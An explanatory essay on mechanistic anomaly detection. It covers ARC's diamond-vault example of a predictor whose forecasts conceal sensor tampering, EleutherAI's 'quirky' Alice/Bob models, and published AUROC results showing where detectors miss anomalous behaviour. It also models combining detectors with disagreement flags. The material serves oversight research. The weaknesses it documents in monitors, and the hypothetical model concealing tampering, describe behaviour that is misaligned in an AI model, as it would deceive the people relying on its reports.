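The method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary-looking input and be absent on a strange one. People also don't need to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

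In practice, a diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and even trusted data may include a little tampering. Christiano deals with this in a simplified case, where $N$ separate reasons make the diamond appear safe with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. People choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all of the trusted cases:

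$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The system accepts a new forecast only if every plausibly good set accounts for it. Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.95% the lock stops a burglar, and in 0.05% someone has tampered with the camera. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not the lock. The system therefore accepts a forecast that depends on the lock and raises an alarm for one that depends on tampering, without anyone having to label which reason is bad.

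This is the agreement rule applied to sets of reasons instead of truth features, and it is similarly cautious. If guards catching a burglar accounted for only 0.03% of trusted cases, a plausibly good set could omit that reason too, and the system would raise an alarm about a harmless event.

### The missing definition of an explanation

In 2022, the Center had no adequate definition of "explanation". It was working on heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. It also had to work out how to find explanations and how to use them to detect anomalies.

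The definition was still missing in 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the Center's plans and describes it as mostly a low priority. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and even "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't observed resembles behaviour you have.

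The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can take much less computation than sampling for one simple kind of network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. For a trained network, the method would also need a description of the structure that training added, and the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of such structure.

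Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's post about the return, says that finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck and is less likely than not to be tractable. It gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and a significant chance, if the approach fails, of this becoming clear within 6 to 12 months. A 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by someone who had also returned to the Center, is more optimistic and reports much clearer answers to most of the open questions than a year earlier.

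The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether a behaviour should have one correct mechanistic description or several. If there can be several, anomaly detection faces the same difficulty as the search for truth features, because two explanations could both fit the trusted data but differ on whether they cover a new input.

### When each signal fires

The agreement rule needs at least two candidates, ideally including one that tracks the truth, and enough trusted labels to discard the bad ones. Anomaly detection needs no truth feature. It does need a large set of trusted cases in which almost nothing is wrong, and an explanation or a substitute for one. Candidates disagree when they give different answers to a question, however the model arrived at its output. An anomaly detector fires when the model works in a new way, whether or not the output is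 wrong. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| Candidates | Anomaly detector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| disagree | fires | A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a recording. The model-belief feature indicates that the diamond is gone. |
| disagree | silent | People wrongly believe that two common drugs are safe together. The model recalls the danger as it recalls other facts. |
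| agree | fires | A thief leaves a fake. Every candidate tracks whether a diamond-shaped object is on the pedestal. |
| agree | silent | An ordinary night on which the diamond is safe. |

People have the strongest reason to stop and investigate when the candidates disagree and the anomaly detector also flags the answer. If only the candidates disagree, as in the drug example, the most likely explanation is an ordinary human mistake, and someone can look up the interaction. The absence of a flag makes the model's answer somewhat more credible, provided that the model's usual way of recalling facts was accurate on trusted questions. The answer could still be wrong, because a model can recall a false claim from its training text in exactly the same way as a true one.

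The fake diamond is the best argument for an anomaly detector, because comparing the candidates can't reveal an error they all share. The predictor still had to represent the swap to forecast the footage, so its forecast depends on something that didn't affect its forecasts on trusted nights. A good detector would pick this up even though no candidate does.

The diamond may not be safe even when neither signal raises an alarm. Both miss a theft that leaves no trace in the sensor data. They can also miss tampering if similar tampering was common in the data that people trusted. The explanation then counts tampering among the normal reasons, and the labels favour candidates that miss it.

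### Results on quirky models

Without a definition of explanation, researchers have tested detectors that look for unusual activations instead. Mallen and colleagues did this with their quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a fixed wrong rule for Bob. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into a list $x$. They then computed the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists on Alice's easy questions, and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance:

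$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list of probe outputs is from the average, allowing for how the probes normally vary together. Suppose two probes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both outputs are 1 above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, it is about 4.5. The detector therefore partly measures disagreement between probes, relative to how much they normally disagree on trusted data. Unlike the range, it can also flag an input when all the probes agree on an unusual value.

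Mallen and colleagues tested whether the score separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The AUROC averaged 0.90 to 0.95 over 11 tasks, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob.

These scores probably overstated how well the detectors worked, because a detector could succeed just by noticing that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, therefore introduced 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. It trained the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with 12 other names of each kind. This made most tasks harder, and some much harder.

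*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports tests of many detectors in this setting on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROC by task. The column for Mallen and colleagues uses one of their standard probes and the original names. The other columns give the average over all detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, plus the best single result for Llama.

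| Task | Mallen and colleagues | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | not tested | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
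| Sentiment of reviews | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on every other task their average performance on Llama was close to or below chance. On hemispheres, inference and science questions, there was little to detect because Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Bob differently. The science questions had a further problem, since over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. The clearest failures are city populations and sentiment, where Llama did treat Bob differently and the detectors still mostly missed it.

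EleutherAI found that the detectors' success depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variation. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. This is worrying because Llama was the more capable model, although two models aren't enough to establish a trend. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and made anomaly detection a lower priority.

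More sophisticated features didn't solve the problem. One detector used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features with only a few active at once, and counted active features that had never been active on trusted data. Across tasks and layers, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the simple distance on raw activations. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60. They come closer to capturing a mechanism and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed, but they were worse overall. Simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve results.

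A detector's performance also depends on the data it has. The best average on Mistral was 0.94, from a detector that had a whole batch of unlabelled test questions and looked for directions in which they varied more than trusted ones. The best detector with only trusted data reached 0.85 in the comparison by Johnston and colleagues. A batch helps when many anomalies share a cause, as Bob's answers do. The vault's owner wants to catch the first theft, so only the lower figure is relevant to that case.

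Johnston and colleagues also reported separate scores for statements on which Alice's and Bob's answers agree and those on which they differ. On Mistral, the batch detector reached 0.93 when the answers agree and 0.96 when they differ, so it can detect that the model is in Bob's mode even when Bob's rule gives the right answer. A pair of probes that track Alice's and Bob's answers instead flags statements on which the two rules differ, whichever name is in the prompt. If both signals worked perfectly, the model's output would be false exactly when both fired. Outside this experiment, an alarm from the detector alone is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows whether any of the candidate features tracks the truth.

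### Harmless novelty

Most new things are harmless, but an anomaly detector may flag them anyway. Christiano describes three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, the AI system stops a thief with a clever defence, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as new as the tampering, and the detector would treat both as equally anomalous.

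The experiments on quirky models partly hide this problem because AUROC depends only on how Bob's hard questions rank against Alice's hard questions. Suppose trusted easy questions have distances of 1 to 3, Alice's hard questions 6 to 8 and Bob's hard questions 9 to 12. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but any threshold set on the easy questions would flag every hard question, Alice's as well as Bob's. Mallen and colleagues point out that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. EleutherAI saw signs of such a shift on questions about city populations, where one of the main directions of variation in Mistral's middle layers separated easy trusted questions from normal hard ones.

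Christiano suggests using two sensors to tell a clever defence from tampering. Suppose a camera films the diamond and a pressure plate sits under it. On a quiet night and after a clever defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief has to fake both readings. The test raises an alarm if it finds a partial explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted data and accounts for each sensor's new reading, but not for the match between them. After a clever defence it shouldn't find one, because anything that accounts for the readings has to include the diamond's presence, which also accounts for the match. The Alignment Research Center thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations work.

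Disagreement flags should, in principle, have less trouble with harmless novelty. After the clever defence, the diamond is on its pedestal and the footage shows it there, so the model-belief and human-belief features both indicate "yes", even if the defence is entirely new. Novelty triggers a disagreement flag only if it affects the candidates differently.

The size of this advantage depends on the candidates and on how disagreement is measured. People who couldn't follow the defence might be less sure that the diamond is safe. If their doubt lowers the human-belief feature to 0.65 while the model-belief feature stays at 0.97, a rule that compares verdicts raises no flag, but a range rule with a threshold of 0.3 does. Candidates found on different tasks may also disagree on any unfamiliar type of question, harmless or not. No published comparison seems to measure both false-alarm rates on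 the same harmless new cases. A convenient first test would use statements from Alice's hard questions on which Bob's rule also gives the right answer.

### Using both signals

Mallen and colleagues note that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing ones, as long as it errs on different cases. To see how much this could help, suppose one question in 10,000 involves tampering. Disagreement flags catch 80% of tampering and, as in the earlier example, falsely flag 2.75% of other questions. An anomaly detector catches 90% of tampering and falsely flags 5% of other questions. The table assumes the two signals err independently.

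| Raise an alarm when | Tampering caught | False alarms per 10,000 questions | Alarms that involve tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| candidates disagree | 80% | 275 | 1 in 345 |
| the detector fires | 90% | 500 | 1 in 557 |
| either fires | 98% | 761 | 1 in 778 |
| both fire | 72% | 14 | 1 in 20 |

Reviewers with time for 50 alarms a day could check every case in which both signals fire, then spend their remaining time on alarms from only one signal. They would catch about 73% of tampering, compared with about 6% if they picked alarms at random. If an unnecessary refusal does little harm, a system should instead refuse whenever either signal fires.

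The assumption of independence is optimistic, because both signals come from the same activations and an unfamiliar question can trigger both. If only 1% of harmless questions triggered both, reviewers would have about 100 such cases a day, and only one in 140 would involve tampering. A detector built from the candidates' outputs, like that of Mallen and colleagues, is especially likely to fail on the same questions as the candidates. A detector that measures how parts of the network affect the output seems a better complement, even if it is somewhat less accurate on its own.

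Current detectors are more useful when they raise an alarm than when they don't. An alarm can be a reason to review a question sooner, but because the detectors score near chance on Llama, the absence of an alarm shouldn't exempt a question from review when the candidates disagree. It also doesn't add much support to a unanimous answer until someone has shown that the detector works on that model and that kind of question.
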